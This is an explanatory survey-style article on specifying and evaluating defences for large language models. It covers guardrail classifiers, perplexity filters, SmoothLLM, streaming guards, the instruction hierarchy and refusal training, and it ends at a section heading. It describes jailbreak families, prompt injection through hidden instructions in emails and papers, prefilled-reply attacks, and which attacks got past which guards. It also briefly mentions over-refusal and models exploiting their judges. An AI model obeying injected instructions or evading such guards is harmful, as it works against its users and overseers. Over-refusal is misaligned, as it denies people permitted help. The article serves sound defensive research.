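# Defender models for language model safety: where a defence sits, which attacks it knows, how it adapts and what it costs

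## What does a defender model specify, and why state one?

A defender model states the assumptions behind a defence for a large language model, the kind of system that runs ChatGPT. It specifies the defence's goal, where it acts, which attacks its designers built it for, how it changes after release and what resources it may use. Security researchers have long used threat models to describe what an attacker wants, knows and can do, but the defender's side often stays implicit. The five-part form comes from *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of prompt security by Hong, Wu and colleagues (October 2025).

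Suppose a developer has trained a chat model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. A user sends it a jailbreak, an input written to make a model break its safety rules, and gets a refusal. That refusal is weak evidence of a good defence. The model might have refused without any added protection. The prompt might have circulated online for a year, long enough for the developer to train a filter on it. The same filter might also block nurses' questions about drug doses or delay every reply by several seconds. To judge the defence, one has to know which attacks it faced, and how much delay and how many blocked harmless requests were considered acceptable.

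### Attacks, guardrails and the basic measures

Besides jailbreaks, defenders worry about prompt injection, in which text, often in a web page or file the model reads, makes the model follow instructions its user or developer did not give. Some academics, for instance, have hidden commands in their papers to write a positive review, in case a reviewer uses a model. *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Barcha Correia, Achjian and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and follows the terms of a March 2025 report by the US standards institute NIST. NIST draws the line slightly differently, calling an attack direct prompt injection when the user types it and indirect prompt injection when a third party plants it in outside material. It classes jailbreaking mainly as direct prompt injection. How an attack reaches the model matters more to a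 defender than what the attack is called, because a filter that inspects only the user's messages will miss an instruction hidden in a PDF.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. With black-box access, they can send inputs and read outputs, like any customer of a chat service. White-box access adds the model's parameters, architecture and gradients (which show how a small change in the input would change the output). Anyone who downloads an open model has this access. Hong and colleagues place a gray-box level between the two, where the attacker sees limited signals such as the probabilities the model assigns to words.

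Researchers test defences against five broad families of jailbreak:

- **Hand-written prompts:** people compose them by trial and error, often as role-play.
- **Machine-optimised suffixes:** a search program appends a string to the request and alters it until the model complies. The best-known method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), produces mostly unreadable strings, some of which also work on models other than the one searched.
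- **Prompts written by another model:** an attacking model drafts a prompt, reads the reply and revises.
- **Disguised requests:** the harmful aim sits inside a cipher, a language with little safety training or a set of innocent-looking fragments.
- **Multi-turn conversations:** the attacker starts on harmless ground and moves towards the forbidden topic over several messages.

This grouping follows Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a separate survey under the same label that deals with guardrails. A guardrail is a check outside the model's weights that inspects an exchange and can block it. When it blocks, the user gets a stock refusal in place of the model's answer. (Hong and colleagues use the word more broadly and include standing instructions to the model.)

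The usual measure of protection is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that end in harmful output or action with the defence in place. Wang and colleagues write the condition for one success as a conjunction:

Assess(guardrail, X) = allow **and** Judge(response, harmful goal) = true

Here X is whatever the guardrail inspects, either the prompt or the response. Both conditions have to hold, so the figure depends on the target model as well as the guardrail. In their tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024 that is now dated, nine attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time on average with no guardrail. Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to classify unsafe text, let 70.4% of the attacks pass when it read only the prompts. The attack success rate was still only 22.7% because Llama-3 refused most of the attacks that got through, so the low rate is due much more to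 Llama-3 than to the guardrail. When the same team put the guardrails in front of Vicuna-13b-v1.5, an older model with weaker safety training, success rates rose for almost every kind of attack.

The measured attack success rate also depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade each response from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a successful attack. If they had also counted a 4, the rate would have been the same or higher.

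The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a defence wrongly flags or blocks. The rate depends heavily on which harmless requests are tested. On 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, the worst guardrail in the study flagged 8.3%. On 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, which look toxic but are benign, the worst flagged 22.1%. The second figure comes from a stress test and probably overstates what a typical user would meet. Another measure is extra delay, which is the response time with the defence minus the response time without it.

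### The fields of the defender model

The first field is the goal. Hong and colleagues sort defences into detection and mitigation. Detection flags a suspicious input, output or internal state but leaves it unchanged for a later step to handle. Mitigation intervenes, for example by rewriting the prompt, retraining the model or filtering the answer. A useful statement of the goal also names the harm, because a public chatbot that must not give weapons advice needs different protection from an assistant that reads email from strangers on its owner's behalf.

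A defender model also specifies the deployment layer, meaning whether the defence acts on the model's input, the model itself or its output. The defender's access limits this choice. A company that rents a model over the internet cannot freely retrain it or read its internal states, so it has to work on the input and output text. The firm that trained the model can use all three layers.

In the survey, knowledge describes whether a defence is meant for attacks of a kind it was designed or trained on (known) or for other attacks (unknown). Adaptivity describes how the defence changes, and has three settings. A static defence keeps its rules and weights fixed between releases, while a dynamic one is updated with attacks observed in use. In proactive self-red-teaming, developers generate attacks on their own model and train or patch against them before outsiders find them. Knowledge and adaptivity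 are separate, since a static filter can stop some attacks its designers never saw, and a filter updated every night may only block prompts that have already been used.

The last field is the budget, which covers latency (the delay a user will put up with), extra inference calls (additional runs of a model for each request) and human involvement. A defence that uses a second model to check each answer adds latency and inference calls. One that sends doubtful cases to a reviewer takes up human time and usually adds a lot of latency too.

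The survey's attacker model has six fields: goal, knowledge, capability, stealth, interaction pattern and budget. The goal may go beyond eliciting forbidden text, and the NIST scheme also lists making a system unusable, manipulating its output to serve the attacker and extracting private data. Knowledge ranges from black-box to white-box. Capability covers what the attacker can change, such as the wording of a prompt, the settings that control how the model selects words, or the weights themselves. Stealth is how well the attack passes for normal use, and interaction pattern is whether it uses a single message or a long conversation. Budget is mostly queries and computation. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, one method could query the target at most 200 times, and GCG ran for 500 optimisation steps.

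The fields that describe the defender and those that describe the attacker affect each other. A defence that reads one message at a time relies on the attack fitting in one message, even if nobody has written that assumption down. A success rate measured with 200 queries may not hold against an attacker who can make many thousands.

### Why equal success rates do not settle the matter

Suppose two defences each let 14% of attacks succeed, and one delays every answer by five seconds. The delay doesn't matter for a service that screens documents overnight. Few users would accept it in a live conversation, so the slower defence isn't really an option there, however well it blocks attacks. The two defences can be compared only once someone has stated how much delay is acceptable.

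Something similar happened in the Llama-3 experiments. The average attack success rate was 13.5% when GuardReasoner, a guardrail that reasons step by step before giving a verdict, checked prompts, and 14.1% when it checked responses. The rate was 14.3% when WildGuard, which classifies without the long reasoning, checked prompts. These gaps are too small to rank the three setups. In the same study, one multi-turn attack had a success rate five percentage points higher with a filter that let through all of its prompts than with no filter, a difference that can only be noise.

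They differed widely in delay. Wang and colleagues scored the speed of thirteen guardrail settings from 0 (slowest) to 1 (fastest). WildGuard on prompts scored 0.88, GuardReasoner on prompts 0.18 and GuardReasoner on responses 0. An operator who needs low latency would choose WildGuard and accept that it flagged more than 10% of the OR-Bench prompts. For an operator who can tolerate the delay, GuardReasoner on responses looks better because it raised far fewer false alarms.

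The average also doesn't show which attacks got through. When GuardReasoner was applied to prompts, six of the seven single-turn attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time and the seventh succeeded 8% of the time. One multi-turn attack, X-Teaming, succeeded 92% of the time. Without X-Teaming, the average falls from 13.5% to about 3.7%. Whether this guardrail is strong or nearly useless therefore depends on something success rates don't show, which is whether the service allows long conversations with persistent strangers.

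Differences in test conditions add to the problem. In a 2026 revision of their survey, Hong and colleagues argue that an attack success rate describes a combination of model, attack, defence, dataset and judge, not a method alone. Readers can use a defender model to see which comparisons are worth attempting, though it does not remove those differences.

### One simple defence, field by field

The perplexity filter, one of the earliest defences against optimised suffixes, has a short defender model. The filter uses a language model to score how improbable a prompt's text is and rejects prompts that score above a threshold.

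| Field | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|
| Goal | Detect and block jailbreak prompts that carry a machine-optimised suffix |
| Deployment layer | Model input |
| Knowledge | Known attacks, namely unreadable suffixes of the GCG kind |
| Adaptivity | Static; one threshold, set in advance |
| Budget | Negligible delay, one pass of a scoring model per prompt, no human review |

Wang and colleagues ran the filter with Llama-2-7b as the scoring model. They set the threshold at the highest score of any plainly worded harmful request in a standard test set, so that ordinary prose would pass. The filter had the lowest false positive rate of the thirteen settings, but it let through 62% of the GCG prompts and every prompt from the other eight attacks. According to the table, the filter was not built for those eight attacks, so its failure there is a reason to pair it with another defence. It was built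 to stop GCG, so letting through 62% of those prompts is a shortfall, at least at this lenient threshold. A stricter threshold would presumably catch more GCG suffixes and reject more odd but innocent text.

### The precedent in intrusion detection

Sorting defences by their assumptions is older than language models. Debar, Dacier and Wespi, at IBM's Zurich laboratory, did it in *Towards a Taxonomy of Intrusion-Detection Systems*, which covers programs that monitor computers and networks for signs of attack. The journal version appeared in *Computer Networks* in April 1999, and *A Revised taxonomy for intrusion-detection systems* followed.

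Their first division is by the information a detector uses. Knowledge-based systems hold descriptions of specific attacks and treat everything else as acceptable. They raise few false alarms, but someone has to keep the descriptions current; the IBM group was adding five or six new vulnerabilities a week to its own database. Behaviour-based systems hold a model of normal activity and treat departures from it as suspect. They can catch attacks nobody has described yet, but they raise many more false alarms. There is also a risk that an intruder active during the learning period will be included in the model of normal activity, and this applies to any defence that learns from live traffic. The survey's distinction between known and unknown attacks is much the same as this division.

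Debar and colleagues also sorted systems by where their data came from, chiefly the logs of a single machine or the packets crossing a network, and by how they responded to a detection. A passive system raises an alarm, while an active one cuts the connection or fixes the vulnerability. Most tools of the time were passive, which they thought sensible for research prototypes because false alarms from an active system would have shut out legitimate users. A guardrail that blocks is an active system, which is why its false positive rate matters so much. Their fourth division separated continuous monitoring from periodic scans.

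The 1999 scheme has no budget field. It includes speed under performance and timeliness, two of its measures of quality, alongside accuracy, completeness and fault tolerance (the detector's own resistance to attack). Completeness means missing no attacks, and the scheme treats it as by far the hardest measure to evaluate, because nobody can have a full list of attacks to test against. An attack success rate has the same weakness, since it covers only the attacks that testers ran.

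The perplexity filter fits their first division awkwardly. Its mechanism is behaviour-based, since it contains a model of ordinary text rather than a list of suffixes, so on the 1999 account it should have some power against unforeseen attacks. But it stopped none of the other eight, most likely because their prompts read like ordinary text and the filter could detect only improbable wording.

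## What can a defence do at the model's input and output?

The perplexity filter examines only the prompt, before the model writes anything. Other checks run after the model has written some or all of its answer. The text available when a check runs determines what it can detect.

### One request, two answers

An input check allows or blocks a prompt before the model answers, so it cannot distinguish between safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. If the check allows the question, one model declines and offers help to people locked out of their own network, while another starts listing steps.

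An output check receives both the question and the answer, so it can pass the refusal and block the list of steps. But by then the model has already written the steps, and if the interface displays words as they arrive, the user may have read some of them.

A model sometimes gives a harmful answer to a harmless request, which an input check would be right to allow. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) mentions a question about how toxic a pesticide is, where the model's long answer drifts, several paragraphs in, into a way of making it.

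To measure how often a prompt and its answer differ in harmfulness, Mishra and colleagues gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters and had another model judge whether each answer complied with a malicious intent. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious in their source datasets, but only 8.5% of all the prompts got a harmful answer from at least one model, and 18 prompts got one from all seven. A filter that blocked every prompt labelled malicious would mostly have blocked prompts that led to no harmful answer.

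That comparison overstates the problem. More than four-fifths of the malicious labels come from two prompt-injection datasets, where the label marks an attempt to override instructions rather than a request for something dangerous. A model can obey an injection and still write something harmless, which the judge would count as safe. The other result, that one prompt has different outcomes on different models, does not depend on those labels.

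### Checks on the request

The perplexity filter needs a formula. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a prompt x of n tokens, perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability the scoring model gives to each token after reading the ones before it, and the sum runs over all n tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the scoring model was, on average, about as unsure as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The filter blocks a prompt when PPL(x) > τ. The lenient τ that Wang and colleagues chose lets every plainly worded harmful request in their reference set, JailbreakBench, pass by construction, and leaves it to the model to refuse them.

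The formula averages over the whole prompt, so a short stretch of gibberish affects the score less in a long text. Suppose each ordinary token contributes 3 to the sum (a perplexity of about 20) and each token of an optimised suffix contributes 9. A prompt with 20 tokens of each kind has a perplexity of about 400. With 180 ordinary tokens and the same 20-token suffix, the perplexity is only about 37. Scoring the text in short windows avoids this dilution, but then each odd passage in an innocent document could trigger a false alarm.

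*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) states that perplexity filtering can readily isolate attacks such as GCG. Wang and colleagues, however, found that their filter missed most of the GCG prompts aimed at Llama-3 but let through only 4% of those aimed at Vicuna, with the same threshold rule. They had optimised the suffixes separately for each target, so the filter was checking different strings. Its effectiveness against GCG therefore appears to depend on which model the attacker optimised against.

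A trained classifier judges text by its meaning. The original Llama Guard, from 2023, takes a list of risk categories and the text to check. It outputs whether the text is safe and, if not, which category it falls under. WildGuard classifies whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the model refused. Prompt Guard is far smaller, at 86 million parameters, and screens only inputs. SelfDefend runs a second language model alongside the target. In one version, this model first summarises the user's intent, then decides whether the request is a jailbreak. Some newer guards, including GPT-OSS-Safeguard, accept a policy written by the operator.

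All of these defences still have to predict from the request how the model will respond. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama Guard 2 caught 71.6% of the prompts that AutoDAN, a search method that produces readable text, had generated against a 70-billion-parameter Llama-3. The paper also shows a prompt asking for a panic-inducing fake news story, which the guard passed as safe and the model then answered in full.

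A safety prompt is a standing instruction that the developer puts around the user's text, such as a reminder to refuse dangerous requests however they are framed. The model reads the instruction and the user's text as one document, with no separate check. This needs no second model and works on a model rented over the internet, but it gives the operator no verdict to log and no threshold to adjust. The attacker's text also influences the same model and can weaken the reminder's effect. Hong and colleagues define a jailbreak partly as a prompt that makes a model violate its instruction hierarchy, the order of priority among the instructions it receives, so a successful jailbreak may be precisely one that outweighs the reminder. Wang and colleagues did not test safety prompts.

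### Changing the request and taking a vote

A GCG suffix is brittle, in that changing a few characters often stops it from working, while a person's ordinary question survives a few typos. SmoothLLM, introduced by Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, makes use of this. It proceeds as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change some characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
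3. Apply a test, JB, that returns 1 if an answer looks jailbroken and 0 if it doesn't. A keyword check will do.
4. Take the vote: V = 1 if (1/N) · Σ JB(LLM(Qⱼ)) > γ, and V = 0 otherwise, where Qⱼ is the j-th altered copy and γ is a chosen margin.
5. Return one of the answers that agree with V.

Suppose there are ten copies and γ = 0.5. If three answers look jailbroken, V = 0 and the user gets one of the other seven. If seven look jailbroken, V = 1 and the user gets one of those seven, because the procedure follows the majority. It never blocks anything outright, so it relies on the alterations having broken the attack in most copies.

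SmoothLLM alters the input but needs the model's answers to reach a decision, so Wang and colleagues class it as an output method. In their tests, with 10% of characters swapped, it cut the success rate of GCG against Llama-3 from 13% to 2%. But the average success rate over nine attacks was 30.3%, worse than the 23.7% with no defence. They attribute this to the character changes, which work mainly against suffix attacks. However, the whole increase comes from one multi-turn attack, whose success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. That result looks like an interaction between SmoothLLM and the way the attack was run. Over the other eight attacks, the average was about 23% with or without SmoothLLM. Among these, it helped against GCG, the attack it was built for, and made hardly any difference to the rest.

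Altering characters also makes answers to ordinary prompts worse. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaces the typos with changes that keep the prompt's meaning, typically paraphrasing and translation. Another language model has to do this rewriting, and *Smoothed Embeddings* points out that this second model must then be defended too.

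Another way to give an input check more information is to have very small models answer the prompt first, as Cai and colleagues did. A jailbreak written for a large model often works on small ones too, so harmful drafts make the prompt suspect. An existing guard model reads the prompt and the drafts, and classifies the prompt before the large model starts. Compared with Llama Guard 2 on the prompt alone, this reduced missed jailbreaks by 32.4% on average, and accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98%. It also did 17.4% better on average than the same guard reading the large model's real answer, but the standard deviation of that gain was 44.7%, so the drafts probably did worse than the real answer in some set-ups. The method presumably also fails when a small model can't follow the attack, for instance when the request is in a cipher it can't decode.

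### Checks on the answer

An output classifier usually reads the prompt as well, since a reply like "Sure, here is the recipe" can't be judged without the question. But its label should depend only on what the answer contains. Lenin and colleagues label a reply unsafe if it opens with a refusal and then explains how the requested act is generally done, and they label a refusal safe even when the request is very harmful.

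Mishra and colleagues measured how much a classifier gains from reading the model's answer as well as the prompt. They ran WildGuard as released on a test set where 3.6% of exchanges were harmful. When it read only prompts, 6% of its alarms were correct, compared with 50% when it also read the answers. Part of that gap comes from the definition of harm, because WildGuard is meant to flag harmful requests when it reads only prompts, and most of those requests ended in refusals. Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on prompts paired with answers. It found 88% of the harmful exchanges, and 75% of its alarms were correct. When they withheld the answers, only 7% of its alarms were correct. This is not a fair test of input checks, because the classifier had always had an answer to read in training, and they did not train one on prompts alone.

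Some cases remain hard even when the defence can see the model's answer. A historian's account of chemical attacks in the First World War and a usable recipe share much of their vocabulary but differ in operational detail. Lenin and colleagues also found that their guard flagged "crack" in a description of pastry and "shoot" in advice on photography.

In self-evaluation, a language model checks its own answer. The system copies the answer into a new prompt, asks the model whether it is harmful, and withholds it if the model answers yes. The operator needs no trained classifier. If the new prompt leaves out the user's message, the original jailbreak isn't there to influence the verdict. But a model that fails to detect some kind of harm when writing an answer may also miss it when checking the answer. Wang and colleagues describe an early version, Self Defense, but did not test it.

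An attacker could inject instructions into any judge built on a language model by hiding them in the text the judge is checking. Wang and colleagues tested the guards of this kind with 203 injection samples. None of the guards wrote unrelated text instead of doing its task, but they flagged the injections as attacks only some of the time.

### Stopping an answer partway

A system that checks only complete answers must either make the user wait or show unchecked text. Streaming checks score the answer while the model is writing it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes a streaming version in which the system sends the user's prompt to the model and the guard at the same time. The guard labels the prompt, and the surrounding software decides whether to continue. If it does, the guard rates the answer safe, unsafe or controversial as each token appears. Anthropic's Constitutional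 Classifiers also score an answer token by token.

These scores need a stopping rule. HaloGuard 2.0, from the company Astroware AI, calculates a probability pₜ that the answer is unsafe up to token t, and stops at the first token where

pₜ ≥ 0.975, **or** pₜ₋₁ and pₜ are both ≥ 0.70.

The high threshold is meant to catch very short harmful answers, which may end before a run of suspicious tokens can build up. The lower one catches answers that turn harmful gradually, and requiring two tokens in a row prevents a single moderate spike from stopping an answer. Once the rule has fired, later tokens can't change the verdict. *NExT-Guard* (2026) scores streaming guards in the same way, counting an answer as unsafe if the guard raises an alarm at any point. Longer answers therefore create more opportunities for a false alarm.

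When an answer is streamed, the guard may also stop it too early, when it was about to turn into a refusal or a textbook overview, or too late, after the user has seen the harmful part. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains its guard to estimate whether a half-finished answer will become harmful, using sampled continuations that another guard has scored for harm.

A monitor can often detect harm early in an answer. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a monitor on partial answers and report that it performed nearly as well as checks on the full text after reading, on average, the first 18% of tokens. Mishra and colleagues used guards trained only on complete answers. With 30% of the tokens, these guards reached about 85–95% of their full-answer score on a measure that combines missed harm and false alarms. However, the length of an answer isn't known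 while the model is still writing it, so a live system can't tell when it has reached 30%, and Mishra and colleagues did not run a complete stop-or-continue monitor. They also note that an attacker who knows about the monitor could have the model begin with something harmless.

Lenin and colleagues found that a guard placed on the output may in effect be classifying the input. In their first training set, 98% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token. A guard could do well on such data by relying on the prompt and ignoring the answer, and theirs largely did. They tested it on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, and it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly.

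Lenin and colleagues needed several attempts to repair the guard. Relabelling 19,033 borderline answers as safe halved the false positive rate but lowered recall, the share of harmful answers found, by 17 percentage points, apparently because the guard began treating whole topics as safe. They then trained on matched pairs of safe and unsafe answers, with a different model writing each side. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose to 88%, but scores on public tests barely moved. They suspect that the guard had partly learned each model's writing style. In the final version, one model wrote both answers in each pair, and about half of the unsafe answers opened with harmless text. Averaging the weights of the original and retrained guards gave 912 false positives on six public test sets, down from 1,465.

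### Why an output check cannot undo an action

Many systems let a model use tools such as a mail program, a browser or a database. Suppose an assistant is summarising the morning's email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward an invoice to an outside address. The model writes a short piece of structured text that names the mail tool and the recipient. The surrounding software carries out the command, and the mail server sends the invoice before the model writes its summary for the user.

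An output check on the summary comes too late, because the summary may be harmless and blocking it would not bring the invoice back. An input check on the user's message would not have helped either, because the user asked only for a summary. The defence has to inspect the tool call after the model writes it and before the software executes it. It also has to treat whatever a tool returns, here the text of the emails, as fresh input. A task with twenty tool calls has twenty such points. A late alarm still helps if the action is reversible, such as saving a draft or moving a file, but it does little once money or private data has been sent out.

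Guards for chat answers generally don't cover tool calls or retrieved documents. Lenin and colleagues say HaloGuard 2.0 checks them only if their text appears in the response.

### The same guard on both sides of the model

Wang and colleagues ran three guard models both on prompts and on answers, which allows a direct comparison of the two positions. They used 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected online, 600 prompts from the multi-turn attack ActorAttack and 315 harmful requests in Bengali. Six further methods each started from the same 100 harmful instructions. The average gives all nine attacks equal weight, so each of the 100 instructions counts ten times as much as each prompt found online. Three of the attacks adapted to the system they were attacking, while the other six used the same prompts against every guard for a given model.

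With no guardrail, the average attack success rate was 64.9% on Vicuna, against 23.7% on Llama-3. With guardrails, which are as dated as the two models, the rates were as follows:

| Guard model | Llama-3, guard on prompts | Llama-3, guard on answers | Vicuna, guard on prompts | Vicuna, guard on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 22.7% | 22.5% | 50.6% | 50.3% |
| WildGuard | 14.3% | 15.8% | 18.5% | 22.5% |
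| GuardReasoner | 13.5% | 14.1% | 15.6% | 19.2% |

The choice of guard matters much more than its position. On Llama-3, the differences between positions are within the noise. On Vicuna they are larger, but they come almost entirely from one attack, LLM-Fuzzer, which succeeded 1% of the time when WildGuard checked prompts and 41% of the time when it checked answers.

The prompts collected online give a cleaner comparison because the sample is large and the prompts were fixed. Without a defence, Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 78 of the 1,000 prompts. Using WildGuard to check the prompts reduced this to 4, and using it to check the answers reduced it to 20. The guard on answers had more information, so its worse result is a little surprising. One reason may be that a guard on prompts can block anything that looks like a jailbreak, whereas a guard on answers has to recognise the harm in each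 text.

A guard that judges prompts by their appearance blocks some harmless ones. WildGuard's false positive rate on OR-Bench was above 10% when it read only the prompts and below 5% when it also read the answers. The other two guards also raised fewer false alarms with the answers. An innocent question about poisons tends to get an innocent answer, which makes it clear that the exchange is harmless. A guard on answers adds more delay, though, because it has to wait for the model to finish.

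Wang and colleagues also report a "pass guardrail rate", which is not directly comparable between guards on prompts and guards on answers. For a guard on prompts, it is the share of attack prompts let through, whatever the model does with them afterwards. For a guard on answers, it is the share of attacks in which harmful text gets past the guard. When Llama-3 refuses, it produces no harmful text, so the attempt counts as a success for the guard. The pass rate for the three guards on answers is therefore identical to the attack success rate for every attack.

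A guard on answers that approved everything would have had a pass rate of 23.7%, because Llama-3 refused or failed to help in the remaining cases. That is lower than the pass rate of any guard on prompts in the study, the best of which let through 28.0%. Moving Llama Guard from prompts to answers changed the attack success rate by only 0.2 points, even though its pass rate fell from 70.4% to 22.5%.

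A fairer measure is the share of harmful answers that a guard removes. WildGuard, when applied to answers, removed about three-quarters of the 78 harmful answers to the online prompts, and Llama Guard removed about a fifth. These shares are approximate because a model's answer to the same prompt can vary between runs.

### Newer guard models

Wang and colleagues tested the 2023 version of Llama Guard. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for judging the safety of reasoning models, lists 2025 as the release year for both Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard. Lenin and colleagues have collected scores for these and other guards, mostly from other developers' reports. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall, on a scale of 0 to 100.

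| Guard model | Parameters | F1 on prompts | F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (2024) | 7 billion | 85.8 | 81.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | 12 billion | 75.9 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (2025) | 8 billion | 86.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (2025) | 8 billion | 86.7 | 80.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (2025) | 20 billion | 88.1 | 80.9 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 (2026) | 0.8 billion | – | 83.6 |

The two columns use different test sets, so comparing them can't show whether prompts or answers are easier to judge. Scores for answers have improved modestly since 2024. WildGuard is about two points behind the best newer model, and Llama Guard 4 is well behind WildGuard. *RealGuard* (2026), which weights the test sets by size, also finds Llama Guard 4 weak on answers, where it missed nearly half of the harmful ones (52.5% recall).

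Some of the remaining errors come from the benchmarks. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 mistakes by an intermediate version of their guard and attributed 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to disagreements over what a policy should forbid. A guard that defines harm more narrowly than the benchmark will lose points for following its own policy, which may explain part of Llama Guard 4's result.

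HaloGuard 2.0's developers measured its score themselves, and it is somewhat inflated. They chose the guard's two stopping thresholds on the same six test sets used for the score, although a check on held-out halves lowered it only to 83.3. They also built the second round of training data around the guard's mistakes, including mistakes on those sets, but screened out copies of the test items. Even so, the guard missed 30% of the harmful answers on WildGuardTest, which includes adversarial prompts. All of these scores come from fixed collections of text, so no attacker was adjusting prompts to get past the guard.

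## What changes when the defence is built into the model?

Guards on the input and output leave the model unchanged, but developers who hold its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can change the model itself. They can train it further, alter its internal calculations while it runs or control what it learns in the first place. Most of these methods add no work when a request arrives. But undoing a bad round of training may mean going back to an earlier copy of the model, whereas an operator can switch off a bad filter in minutes.

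### Training a model to refuse

For refusal training, a developer collects harmful requests and pairs each with a refusal. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to make those refusals more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and training favours the answers that this second model scores highly. Wong, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations*, write the general objective as

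L_total = L_task + λ · L_safety

where L_task measures errors on ordinary work, L_safety measures errors on safety examples, and λ sets how much the safety examples count. Overly cautious examples lead to over-refusal, in which the model turns down harmless requests, while permissive ones weaken the protection. Setting λ too high would presumably also cause over-refusal.

Refusal training can leave a model able to write harmful answers. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 12.4% of plainly worded harmful requests. That rose to 84.9% when an attacker supplied the opening words of the harmful answer.

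### Training an order of priority among instructions

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks system messages from the model's provider first, then messages from the developer of an application, then the user's messages, and last the text that tools return, such as web pages. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the policy as a set of permitted responses that shrinks with each role:

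Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that overlap contains any response; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

B₀ contains every possible response, and Cᵢ contains the responses that satisfy the instructions from role i, starting with the system message. Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it. No response satisfies both instructions, so the model should disregard the user's request. If the user instead asks for a reply in French, a response can satisfy both, and the model should comply.

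This rule, read literally, would not stop the hidden instruction to forward an invoice. An assistant can both summarise the morning's email and forward the invoice, so there is no conflict unless a higher-ranked message forbids unrequested actions. The model also has to treat text from tools as data rather than instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) describes this separation as a related property and lists training methods aimed at it.

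Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to follow the instruction hierarchy. Each task had a high-priority instruction, such as a banned word or a required format, and a short Python program that checked whether the response obeyed it. The researchers avoided using language models as judges because the model in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. A second model wrote the conflicting messages and adapted them to the model in training, so the attacks did not come from a fixed list. The tasks were kept easy so that failures would reflect the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task.

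Retraining raised the model's average robustness on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, even though they averaged 33 attempts per task against the original and 52 against the retrained model. However, the tasks were of the same types as those in training.

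Evidence from other kinds of test is more mixed. After training, the model resisted 100% of the prompt injections in OpenAI's internal collection, up from 44%, but those attacks were fixed in advance. Its score on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, rose only from 88% to 91%, and its score on OpenAI's test of conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%.

A model can also score well on such tasks by refusing whenever it sees a word like "password". To discourage this, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left these tasks out, average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. The full training lowered the share of comparisons in which the model's answers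 beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66%, but its science and mathematics scores held steady.

### Training against a known attack

Ordinary adversarial training adds attack prompts to the training data and teaches the model to refuse them. The prompts come from a fixed collection or from one known attack method. Some developers instead train the model against an attacker that keeps learning. Hong and colleagues report that larger models are not consistently more robust, although they need fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training.

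Zou and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model that is now dated. One had only refusal training, another (R2D2) had adversarial training against GCG, and the third had circuit breakers, which change the model's internal processing of harmful text. The table gives attack success rates from 2024 and scores on MT-Bench, a chat-quality test scored out of 10.

| Test | Refusal training | Adversarial training on GCG | Circuit breakers |
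|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the prompt) | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the reply | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Average of all ten settings | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

R2D2's adversarial training gave the best result against GCG, the attack used in training, but helped much less against PAIR. Chat quality also dropped a lot. Some of that drop may come from the rest of R2D2's training, because the model had only supervised fine-tuning. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the attack prompts.

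### Circuit breakers and internal representations

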